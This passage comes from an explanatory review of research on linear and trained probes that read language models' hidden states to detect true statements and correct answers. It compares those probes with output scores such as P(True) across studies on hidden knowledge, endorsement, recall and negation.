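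This flexibility makes overfitting easy. With 5,120 numbers in each hidden state, as in Qwen-3 14B, a linear probe can sort almost any 5,000 statements perfectly, even if their labels are random, so its accuracy has to be measured on statements left out of training. Researchers should also choose the layer without looking at the test statements, since the best of 40 layers on the test set may have scored highest by chance. Villuri and colleagues, whose data had 30 logical structures, trained each probe on 29 of them and tested it on the remaining one.

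Much of the later work builds on two studies from 2023. Azaria and Mitchell, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on hidden states to detect false statements. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that simple true and false statements separate along a direction in hidden-state space, so a linear probe can be enough to tell them apart.

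### Finding a direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues had already proposed a way to find such a direction without labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turn each yes/no question into two statements, one answering it "Yes" and the other "No". One of the two must be true, but the method doesn't need to know which. The probe gives the statements probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ of being true, and training minimises the average of

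(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement 0.5, so the second term penalises indecision. The loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. If the probe calls both statements true, with 0.9 each, the loss is 1.45. Before training, the researchers subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and do the same for the "No" statements. Otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting the word "Yes".

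A consistent probe has the same loss if it swaps true and false throughout, so someone still has to work out which end of the direction means "true". More seriously, the loss never refers to truth, so any property that one statement in each pair has and the other lacks would satisfy it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) notes that later work has questioned whether such methods find knowledge or just the most prominent feature of the text.

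### When the probe and the answer disagree

Probes are often more accurate than the model's own outputs, and some researchers have concluded that models "lie", giving one answer while representing another. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation on three sets of questions, about reading passages (BoolQ), science (SciQ) and common sense (CREAK). They trained a linear probe on the last layer and rescaled its scores so that the scores for each question's possible answers added up to one. Scores of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", for example, would become 0.75 and 0.25. This let them compare the probe's probabilities directly with the model's.

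If the model were doing something like lying, the probe would be confident in the right answer while the model was confident in a wrong one. Such cases were not prominent. In many cases, the probe did better because its probabilities were better calibrated on uncertain questions. For example, if the probe favors the right answer on 60 of 100 uncertain questions and the model on only 50, the probe's accuracy on those questions is ten points higher, even if it never contradicts a confident answer from the model. In other cases, the probe and the model did well on different questions, and combining them improved accuracy further.

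### Reading the tokens that contain the answer

A chat model often gives its answer within a longer reply, such as "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine." A probe that reads the last token may miss much of what the hidden states contain about "Paris". Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, therefore located the exact answer tokens, which make the reply right or wrong. They found that information about correctness was concentrated in these tokens, and that probes reading them generally detected errors better than P(True) did.

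They also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. This raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 63% to 71% for the post-trained version of Mistral-7B, but did not improve it for the base version. The post-trained model's result is better than most in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, where models prompted to choose among their own answers seldom gained much. But a probe learns from graded answers, which those models did not have.

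### Ranking answers to the same question

Pooling answers to different questions can make a probe look better than it is, as it can with P(True), so Gekhman and colleagues compare only answers to the same question. They pair right answers with plausible wrong ones and define a model's knowledge of a fact, K, as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Ties count as failures. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, though the experiment used only one. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the right answer scores higher in every pair and 0 otherwise.

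K depends on which score ranks the answers. A model has hidden knowledge if a hidden-state score gives a higher average K than any output score, by a statistically significant margin. Nobody can test every possible output score, so the researchers tested answer likelihood, answer likelihood corrected for length, and P(True).

The researchers asked the models roughly 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. The answers are hard to guess, and each question usually has one clear answer. The models were post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, each model generated one answer by taking the most likely token at every step, then 1,000 more by random sampling. The reference answer was missing from these in 64% of questions, so the researchers added it.

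Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the answers against the reference. From 1,080 grades checked by hand, the researchers estimate that it was more than 99% accurate. That figure makes the grader look more reliable than it was, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1. Of the answers about manufacturers that it marked as right, about 9% were wrong.

The probe was a logistic regression trained on 2,000 other questions. The researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one from the same model. If they had included questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to recognise those questions instead of judging the answers. They didn't test whether this precaution was necessary.

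The probe had the highest average K for every model and every kind of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

P(True) beat both versions of answer likelihood in all twelve comparisons. So even without a probe, the models could verify answers better than their likelihood of generating them would suggest. In Llama, P(True) closed most of the gap between answer likelihood and the probe.

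### The Volvo question in detail

In the Volvo B58 example, answer likelihood gets only three of the eight pairs right, because it ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" but ranks "Volvo Buses" last. Correcting for length reduces this to two, because it raises the longer answer "BMW Group" just above "Volvo" (0.114 to 0.110).

Only the probe gets all eight pairs right. P(True) gets five right. It misses one pair because it gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same top score, and two more because it scores "Volvo" below "BMW" and "BMW Group".

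The result depends on the choice of wrong answers. If the researchers had compared only "Volvo" with "BMW engines", all four scores would have ranked them correctly, and the test would have shown no sign of hidden knowledge. Sampling from the model made the test harder by supplying "BMW", the model's most likely answer.

### Right answers that never appear

Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, though it did generate "Volvo". For 56% of all questions, none of the samples was right. Yet for 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the reference answer had a likelihood below 1%.

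These answers must be very unlikely, because an answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 attempts about 95% of the time. The probe can't have ranked them first by copying answer likelihood. In its training data, the right answers were the model's top choices and the wrong ones were less likely, so a probe that had learned to track likelihood would have ranked these answers near the bottom.

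Luck could explain some cases, but probably not most. With six candidates, as in the Volvo question, a random order would put "Volvo Buses" first one time in six. But questions about spouses averaged more than 200 graded answers each, so a right answer would rarely come first by chance. These results don't show that the model could never state the fact, since a different prompt might elicit it.

### Choosing among 1,000 answers

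If a probe ranks answers well, it should help pick correct ones from a model's samples. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with each selection method Gekhman and colleagues used.

| Answer chosen | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Most common sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
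| Highest answer likelihood | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| A right answer whenever one was sampled | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe raised average accuracy by 2.5 points over the model's top answer, but by only 1.4 points over choosing the answer with the highest likelihood. The comparison doesn't include P(True), the best output score in the ranking test, so it can't show whether the probe would choose better than the model's own verdicts.

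Adding the right answer to the candidates raised accuracy to 32.0%. The gain came from questions where the probe chose the right answer once it was added, but the models had never generated it. This isn't a practical method, since someone has to supply the answer. The models also generated many right answers that the probe didn't choose. Choosing a right answer whenever the samples contained one would have given an accuracy of 44.3%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these right answers were lucky guesses, in which case the hidden states might contain nothing to identify them.

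Gemma had the largest gap between probe and outputs in the ranking test, but it gained the least when the probe was used to choose answers, only one point. Average K can be high because right answers rank above many unlikely wrong ones, but only the top-ranked answer matters when choosing one. The 57% gap therefore overstates how much Gemma's answers would improve if software chose them by hidden state.

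### Giving the output the same training

A weakness of the main comparison in *Inside-Out* is that the probe learned from labelled right and wrong answers to the same four kinds of question as in the test, while P(True) came from a prompt with no examples. *Inside-Out* removed overlapping questions, so the probe couldn't have memorised the answers. But the probe could have learned how to weigh the available evidence for these kinds of question, and the P(True) prompt gave the model no chance to do this.

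This weakness matters because the definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every output score. Those scores include P(True) with worked examples and a classifier trained on several output probabilities. Showing that a probe beats three untrained scores is good evidence of a gap between the probe and those scores, but weaker evidence that the outputs lack the information.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained the probe and the output verdict on the same data. They collected about 20,000 answers graded as right or wrong, from 16 datasets, for six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The probe was a small neural network trained on the last layer's hidden states, with the language model left unchanged. For the output verdict, they fine-tuned the model to say whether a proposed answer was correct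 by choosing between two tokens.

The fine-tuned verdict separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probe did. The difference was clearest when the models wrote answers to exam questions instead of choosing from a list. About 1,000 graded examples were enough for fine-tuning to outperform the untrained methods.

The probe in this test may have been weak, though. It read only the last layer, while Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on each layer and kept the best. On the open questions, the last-layer probe did no better than a classifier trained on general-purpose text embeddings, which don't use the model's hidden states. Fine-tuning also changes the hidden states, so a fine-tuned model may give good verdicts because it learned to express information it already had, or because it learned to judge better. In either case, the verdicts don't prove that the original outputs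 contained the same information.

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model. After they fine-tuned it on questions with their true answers, its accuracy was 6.9 points higher than the probe's on SciQ and 4.0 points higher on CREAK, but 1.7 points lower on BoolQ. The comparison isn't exact, because they fine-tuned the model only on true answers but trained the probe on both true and false ones.

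Both studies suggest that part of a probe's usual advantage comes from its training. Neither study ranks many answers to the same question, so they don't show how much of the 40% gap would remain if the model were trained in the same way to produce P(True). A direct test would be to fine-tune the model to give verdicts on the 2,000 questions that Gekhman and colleagues used, then compare those verdicts with the scores of a probe trained on the best layer.

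### A cut-off in the wrong place

Villuri and colleagues measured how much information about a verdict reaches the output. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as a swapped name or an added "not". The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

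Before a model outputs a token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. Subtracting the logit for "NO" from the logit for "YES" gives a margin, which is above zero when "YES" has the higher score. In Qwen3-0.6B, all the margins were above zero, but they tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Ranking the conclusions by margin gave an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe.

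Most of the information was therefore present in the output probabilities, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. When the researchers fitted a new cut-off on 29 of the logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

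Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin close to zero and raised accuracy to about 82%, but the AUC only rose from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples mostly corrected the model's bias toward "YES" and did little to improve its ranking, much as Kadavath and colleagues found with P(True).

The probe's advantage was much smaller in larger models.

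| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written verdicts | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to "YES" or "NO" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model wrote worse verdicts than the 4-billion-parameter one because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Comparing a probe with the model's written replies would have made these formatting failures look like hidden knowledge.

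Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others have called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their results support this for their logic task, but a misplaced cut-off can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the ranking. Liu's accuracy comparisons are more susceptible to this problem.

The tasks also differ in that the logic task requires a model to reason from premises in the prompt, while *Inside-Out* requires it to recall facts from training. The logic task was also easy for the larger models, so the probe could not improve much on their output.

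The gap was larger on another task, in which the model judged a claim about where an ant ended up after moving around a grid. For routes of two or three steps, which Qwen3-0.6B could only partly follow, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. For routes of four to six steps, both were close to chance, at 0.538 and 0.581. Hidden states may have the greatest advantage when a model has partly worked out an answer, and the same could be true of facts it only partly recalls.

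The form of the verdict can also affect the ranking. When the researchers replaced "YES" and "NO" with "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the margin's AUC in Qwen3-4B fell to 0.03 for one order of the options. The model still separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but in reverse. Gekhman and colleagues also used letters for P(True), though with "A" for correct. If their models handled these letters imperfectly, some of the probe's advantage may come from the prompt.

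### Larger models and other comparisons

Gekhman and colleagues studied only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters because generating and grading so many answers is expensive. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to extending their study to larger models. It tested the post-trained versions of OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on multiple-choice questions written from academic papers in that data. The models answered the questions and then judged their answers. The table gives percentages for the first two rows and scores out of 100 for the two methods that read hidden states.

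| | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 75.5 | 79.8 | 83.0 |
| Right verdicts on its own answers | 28.0 | 62.5 | 83.8 |
| Linear probe | 80.2 | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| SAPLMA, another trained classifier | 75.7 | 83.0 | 82.6 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that models contain information that their outputs don't reflect, and that this shortfall shrinks as models get larger. However, the improvement in verdicts from 28% to 84% could come mostly from a change in how readily the models accept an answer. The 7B model's 28% is close to the 24.5% it would have scored by rejecting all its answers, and the 32B model's 84% is close to the 83.0% it would have scored by accepting all of them. The low score may therefore mean only that the cut-off is in the wrong place, as with Qwen3-0.6B, and the high score is weak evidence of good judgement.

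The two methods that read hidden states also show opposite trends, with the linear probe's score falling as model size increases and SAPLMA's rising. Neither score measures how well the method ranks many answers to the same question. The study therefore can't show whether the gap in *Inside-Out* would persist at 32 billion parameters.

Outputs can do better than a probe. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), P(True) detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.84 across eight settings, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe. Asking the models to write their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked much worse, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.59. The written numbers took only 3 to 19 different values in each setting, while P(True) took at least 440. Gekhman and colleagues also got poor results from written confidence ratings in early trials. Comparing probes with written ratings would therefore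 make outputs seem less informative than they are.

This doesn't contradict the *Inside-Out* result, because *Knowing Without Naming* pools answers to different questions. Its best predictor of a model's failure was how often five other models failed on the same question, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. A score can therefore do well on this pooled data just by tracking how hard each question is.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that a probe trained on a model's own hidden states predicted that model's correctness no more reliably than a probe trained on another model's hidden states, except on factual questions where the models disagreed. The exception matters for *Inside-Out*, which is about facts. But a probe's success on questions that most models get right, or most get wrong, is poor evidence of knowledge hidden in one model.

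## What correctness probes respond to

A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones will use anything in the hidden states that differs between the two groups. If a model is usually right about famous people and wrong about obscure ones, a probe can score well just by detecting fame. It would then miss false statements about famous people. To find out what a probe responds to, researchers look for cases where correctness and a likely substitute for it would lead to opposite predictions.

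### Recalling something about the subject

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mostly detect whether a model is using something it has learned about the subject. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong but comes from a real association with Obama. If the model has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston, it may still say she was born in Portland. Cheang and colleagues call the first kind of error an associated hallucination and the second an unassociated one.

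To sort real errors this way, the researchers gave two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, they ran the prompt again while blocking attention to the person's name, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed the error as an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

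The researchers then tested how well several scores separated each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUC.

| Score | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

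All three scores detected unassociated hallucinations well. The probability of the answer detected associated hallucinations no better than guessing, and the probes did only somewhat better.

A probe's performance on a mixed test therefore depends on which errors the test contains. When Llama-3-8B answered questions about the people with the least-viewed Wikipedia pages, 94% of its answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the people with the most-viewed pages, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated hallucinations made up nearly a third of the errors.

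Fine-tuning also failed to separate associated hallucinations from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to decline prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep answering those it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. It declined only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% for prompts it had answered correctly.

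Part of this similarity follows from the sorting rule, which selects wrong answers that depend on the person's name, as right answers do. The researchers acknowledge this and, as a separate check, corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, which the rule doesn't use. The output again changed about as much for associated hallucinations as for right answers.

Under the rule, every associated hallucination depends on the name more than the average right answer does. If half the right answers fall below that average, a probe that measured only this dependence could reach an AUC of about 0.75 without any information about truth. The AUC of 0.69 is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states contain a truth signal separate from recall.

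The study covers only four kinds of fact about people and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also compares answers about different people, whereas Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to the same question. Their probe put "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", and "BMW" looks like an associated error. Recall of the subject alone wouldn't explain that ranking, since both answers are about the same engine code.

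### Recognising hard questions

A probe can also predict success by detecting which questions are hard. *Masked by Consensus* tests this by using one model's hidden states to predict whether another model will answer correctly. Gemma's hidden states can encode how hard a question is, but not directly what Llama has memorised. If a probe on Llama's own states predicts Llama's success no better than a probe on Gemma's, the Llama probe may be detecting only difficulty.

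The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. Each probe read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so it predicted whether the model would answer correctly, rather than evaluating a particular answer.

Across all the questions, only Gemma's own states did noticeably better than the best alternative, by about 0.02 in AUC on the factual questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that larger models fine-tuned to predict whether exam answers were right similarly had no advantage on their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B itself did.

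However, agreement between models can hide the advantage of having information specific to one model. Any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. A probe on Gemma's states that perfectly predicted whether Gemma would be right would also be right about Llama on about 80% of the factual questions, without using any information about Llama. Information specific to Llama could improve the predictions only on the other 20%.

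The researchers therefore tested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't train new probes on these questions, because a new probe could have learned to predict Gemma's result and reverse it.

On these questions, a model's own states gave better predictions in all nine factual comparisons (three models on three sets of questions). The researchers put the advantage at about 5%, but this is a share of the distance left to a perfect score:

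(AUC from own states − AUC from other states) / (1 − AUC from other states).

The advantage in AUC was only 0.015 to 0.034 when the comparison models included the larger Qwen-3-32B, and it was statistically significant in seven of the nine cases. These figures imply that probes on a model's own states could predict very little once shared difficulty was removed, with an AUC of about 0.50 to 0.57, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.80 over all the questions.

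The test may also overstate what a model's own states reveal. On questions where the models disagree, any sign that Gemma will be right is a sign that Llama will be wrong. A probe trained on all the questions would treat it as a sign that Llama will be right too, so some of the gap could come from the competing probe's errors. Even so, the gap is evidence that hidden states contain information specific to one model, because a probe that detected only how hard a question is for both models would do equally well with either model's states.

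In maths, a model's own states gave no advantage even where the models disagreed. On GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, other models' states gave better predictions than the model's own at most layers, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. The researchers suggest that success in maths depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can process, while success on factual questions depends on what a particular model has memorised. On factual questions, the advantage of a model's own states appeared from around layers 10 to 15 onward, which fits earlier evidence about where models recall facts.

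Much of what the probes detected on factual questions was familiarity with the subject. In another test, the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, listed after the words "This text discusses". On the three factual sets, probes trained on the hidden states for these lists kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. This resembles the recall that Cheang and colleagues describe.

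Comparing answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, did this with programs written by Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and several methods predicted which would pass the tests. On a programming language they hadn't been trained on, the methods had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.81 across problems but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. For Qwen3-Coder, the best score within a problem came from asking the model whether the program was correct.

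Some signal remains after this correction. For gpt-oss-20b, the trained methods reached 0.69 to 0.78 within a problem when the programming language was the same as in training. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split early in a model's reasoning. With question difficulty accounted for, hidden states added little across questions but still separated two answers to the same question.

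### Right answers that the model rejects

Two answers to the same question can also differ in whether the model would endorse them if asked. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tests whether probes respond to the model's judgement or to whether the answer is actually correct.

Four models answered maths problems and questions about which actor played a film character, with eight attempts at each. Lu kept the questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and picked one right answer and one wrong answer to each. Lu then asked the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu copied the hidden state at the end of the answer, before the yes-or-no question appeared, so the wording of that question couldn't affect it.

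This gives four kinds of answer, which Lu calls cells A to D. The table shows how many answers fell into each cell in two of the eight sets.

| Cell | Answer | Model's verdict | Llama-3.1-8B, films | Qwen2.5-7B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | endorsed | 927 | 2,139 |
| B | right | rejected | 1,853 | 168 |
| C | wrong | endorsed | 293 | 1,719 |
| D | wrong | rejected | 2,487 | 588 |

The models judged these answers poorly. Llama rejected two-thirds of its right answers about films, and Qwen endorsed three-quarters of its wrong answers in maths.

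Only cells B and C can show whether a signal tracks correctness or endorsement, because the two agree in cells A and D. A signal for correctness should score right answers that the model rejects (B) above wrong answers that it endorses (C), and a signal for endorsement should do the opposite.

Lu calculates a direction for each from the average hidden states of the four cells:

endorsement = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

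correctness = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2.

The first direction is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers when correctness is held fixed, and the second is the difference between right and wrong answers when the verdict is held fixed. Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, the difference between right answers the model endorses and wrong answers it rejects. A probe trained only on cases where the model judges correctly would therefore mix the two directions.

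Lu calculated the directions on one subject and tested them on cells B and C from the other, averaging the AUC over the middle and later layers. The table's last column is for an ordinary difference-of-means probe, which does not use the model's verdicts.

| Model | Trained on → tested on | Endorsement direction ranks endorsed answer higher | Correctness direction ranks right answer higher | Ordinary probe ranks right answer higher |
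|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths → films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → maths | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths → films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films → maths | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | maths → films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films → maths | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths → films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.126 |
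| OLMo-3-7B | films → maths | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.314 |

The endorsement direction worked in all eight tests, while the correctness direction scored below 0.5, worse than guessing, in every one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correctness direction from maths scored the wrong answer higher in 78% of pairs from the film questions. The ordinary probe also followed the model's verdicts in all eight tests, even though Lu had trained it only on correctness.

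The move to a new subject doesn't fully explain the difference between the two directions. When Lu tested the correctness direction on new questions about the same subject, it beat guessing only for Llama-3.1-8B in maths, with an AUC of 0.693. The other seven scores were between 0.219 and 0.483. Adjusting for the likelihood and length of the answers didn't remove the difference either. On two multiple-choice tests, the pattern also held when the models gave their verdicts as "X" or "Y", so it doesn't depend on the word "Yes".

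The correctness direction may do worse than guessing because the verdicts are a crude measure of endorsement. Lu counts an answer as endorsed if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 or more, so 0.75 and 0.99 count the same. If right answers in the endorsed group tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, the correctness direction would partly measure how strongly the model endorses an answer.

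Lu's sample leaves out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, as well as pairs in which either verdict was uncertain. For OLMo-3-7B in maths, this last rule left only 362 of 1,584 pairs. The results therefore don't show how often correctness and endorsement conflict in ordinary use. They also cover only models with up to 14 billion parameters and directions calculated from averages. Logistic regression might find a correctness signal that these directions miss.

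### Following an answer through a conversation

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found a related pattern with a probe trained on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions. Tran left the probe unchanged while a simulated user asked the model to answer again. When the model gave a wrong answer both times, the probe's score rose by 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. It seemed to rise for whichever answer the model settled on.

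This also held for Llama-3-8B, but not reliably for four other models. The score fell for two of them, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. Tran's result therefore only partly supports Lu's.

When the user argued for a wrong answer, the AUC of a correctness probe on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while the AUC of P(True), the model's explicit verdict, stayed at about 0.86. This complicates the idea that probes simply detect the verdict a model would give.

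*PAIR* (2026) tested probes on conversations that already contained a mistake. Some of the next turns were consistent with the mistake and others corrected it. *PAIR* concludes that the hidden-state probe mainly tracked whether the new turn was consistent with the earlier text, not whether it was correct.

### Endorsement and correctness

If a probe follows endorsement, the model is classifying claims by the verdict it would give if asked, not by whether they are true. The two usually agree on tests, because a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France will also endorse the claim. They differ when the model is wrong, and a probe that detects only endorsement will miss any error the model endorses, however accurately it predicts the verdict. In Lu's sample of maths answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe that predicted every verdict would have classified only 59% of the answers correctly.

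Such a probe could still be useful. Models often reject their own answers, so a signal of whether the model endorses an answer can be more accurate than the answer's likelihood. The probe could also take less compute than asking the model, or be less sensitive to the question's wording. But it would be evidence that the model judges an answer consistently, not that it contains knowledge beyond that judgment.

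Lu's own data provide one argument against this interpretation. Lu also used all four cells to compare answers to the same question, estimating the effects of correctness and the verdict separately. Along the transferred correctness direction, the coefficients for correctness were positive in all eight tests, ranging from 0.10 to 0.23. Those for the verdict were two to four times as large in each test, ranging from 0.35 to 0.69. Right answers therefore scored somewhat higher than wrong ones that received the same verdict. This difference could be a truth signal, but it could also reflect how strongly the model endorsed each answer.

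*Inside-Out* offers another reply. Its probe ranked answers better than P(True) did, so it wasn't merely reproducing P(True). But the probe had learned from labelled answers, so it might only measure the model's opinion more precisely than a single prompt does.

A stronger test of a probe is whether it can predict when the model's verdict is wrong, since the verdict alone doesn't reveal this. Campos and colleagues first tried this on programs in the language used to train the probes. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the model's confidence in that verdict. For gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.77 and 0.54. Hidden states therefore contain information about whether a verdict is right that the model's confidence doesn't capture. However, these scores pool programs for different problems, which can inflate them. For a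 new programming language, the researchers also compared programs within the same problem, and the probes' AUC was only 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.65 for gpt-oss.

Campos and colleagues also found that a part of the hidden state can control a verdict without indicating whether it is right. When they copied a small component of gpt-oss-20b's hidden state for one program into its hidden state for another, the model gave the first program's verdict over 90% of the time in some layers. Yet probes on the same component predicted whether verdicts were right with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new programming language, no better than probes on random components. In Qwen3-Coder, the corresponding component did help predict which verdicts were right.

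These objections also don't fully explain the small factual advantage in *Masked by Consensus*. Shared difficulty can't explain it, because the advantage appears where one model succeeds and another fails. Endorsement of a particular answer is a less direct explanation, since the probe reads the hidden state before the model writes an answer. But the advantage could still come from recall. The hidden state may show that this model has stored something about the subject, which usually leads to a right answer and sometimes to an associated hallucination.

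Recall and endorsement may often occur together. A model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago might also endorse the claim that he was born there. Cheang and colleagues didn't ask their models for verdicts, and Lu didn't sort wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject, so neither study shows whether the errors that look like recall are the ones models endorse. A test could pair right and wrong answers to the same question, matched for how strongly the model endorses them and how much they depend on the subject. If a probe still ranked the right answers higher, the result would be hard to explain by difficulty, recall or endorsement.

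## Whether probes work on new subjects and wordings

If a model's hidden states contained a general signal for truth, a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on reworded versions of those statements and on statements about animals. Earlier results are mixed. In Lu's tests, the signal that carried over between films and maths was mostly the model's own verdict. Orgad and colleagues found that error probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills.

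### Adding "not" to a sentence

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probe for LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. They trained it on statements about six subjects, such as animals and companies, and tested it on scientific facts. It was 81–83% accurate, depending on the layer.

They then negated the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, well below chance. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%, so the word changed some judgments, but fewer than it should have.

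When the researchers added the original versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only slightly, to 53–60%. However, the negated examples made up only about 3% of the training data, so a probe could fit nearly all of it without learning how "not" changes a statement's meaning.

They also tried the method of Burns and colleagues, which needs no labels, on statements paired with their negations. The probes reached a very low loss but were only 50–57% accurate, so they probably separated the two statements in each pair by something other than truth.

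Levinstein and Herrmann's wider objection is that researchers can only label statements they are sure are true or false. The true statements in such a list are also the ones people commonly believe, so a probe could learn either property.

### A second direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated statements with two directions in hidden-state space. Moving along the general truth direction, t_G, leads from false statements to true ones whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, leads from false to true for ordinary statements but from true to false for negated ones. The hidden state of a statement is then roughly

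h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the average for the subject, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one.

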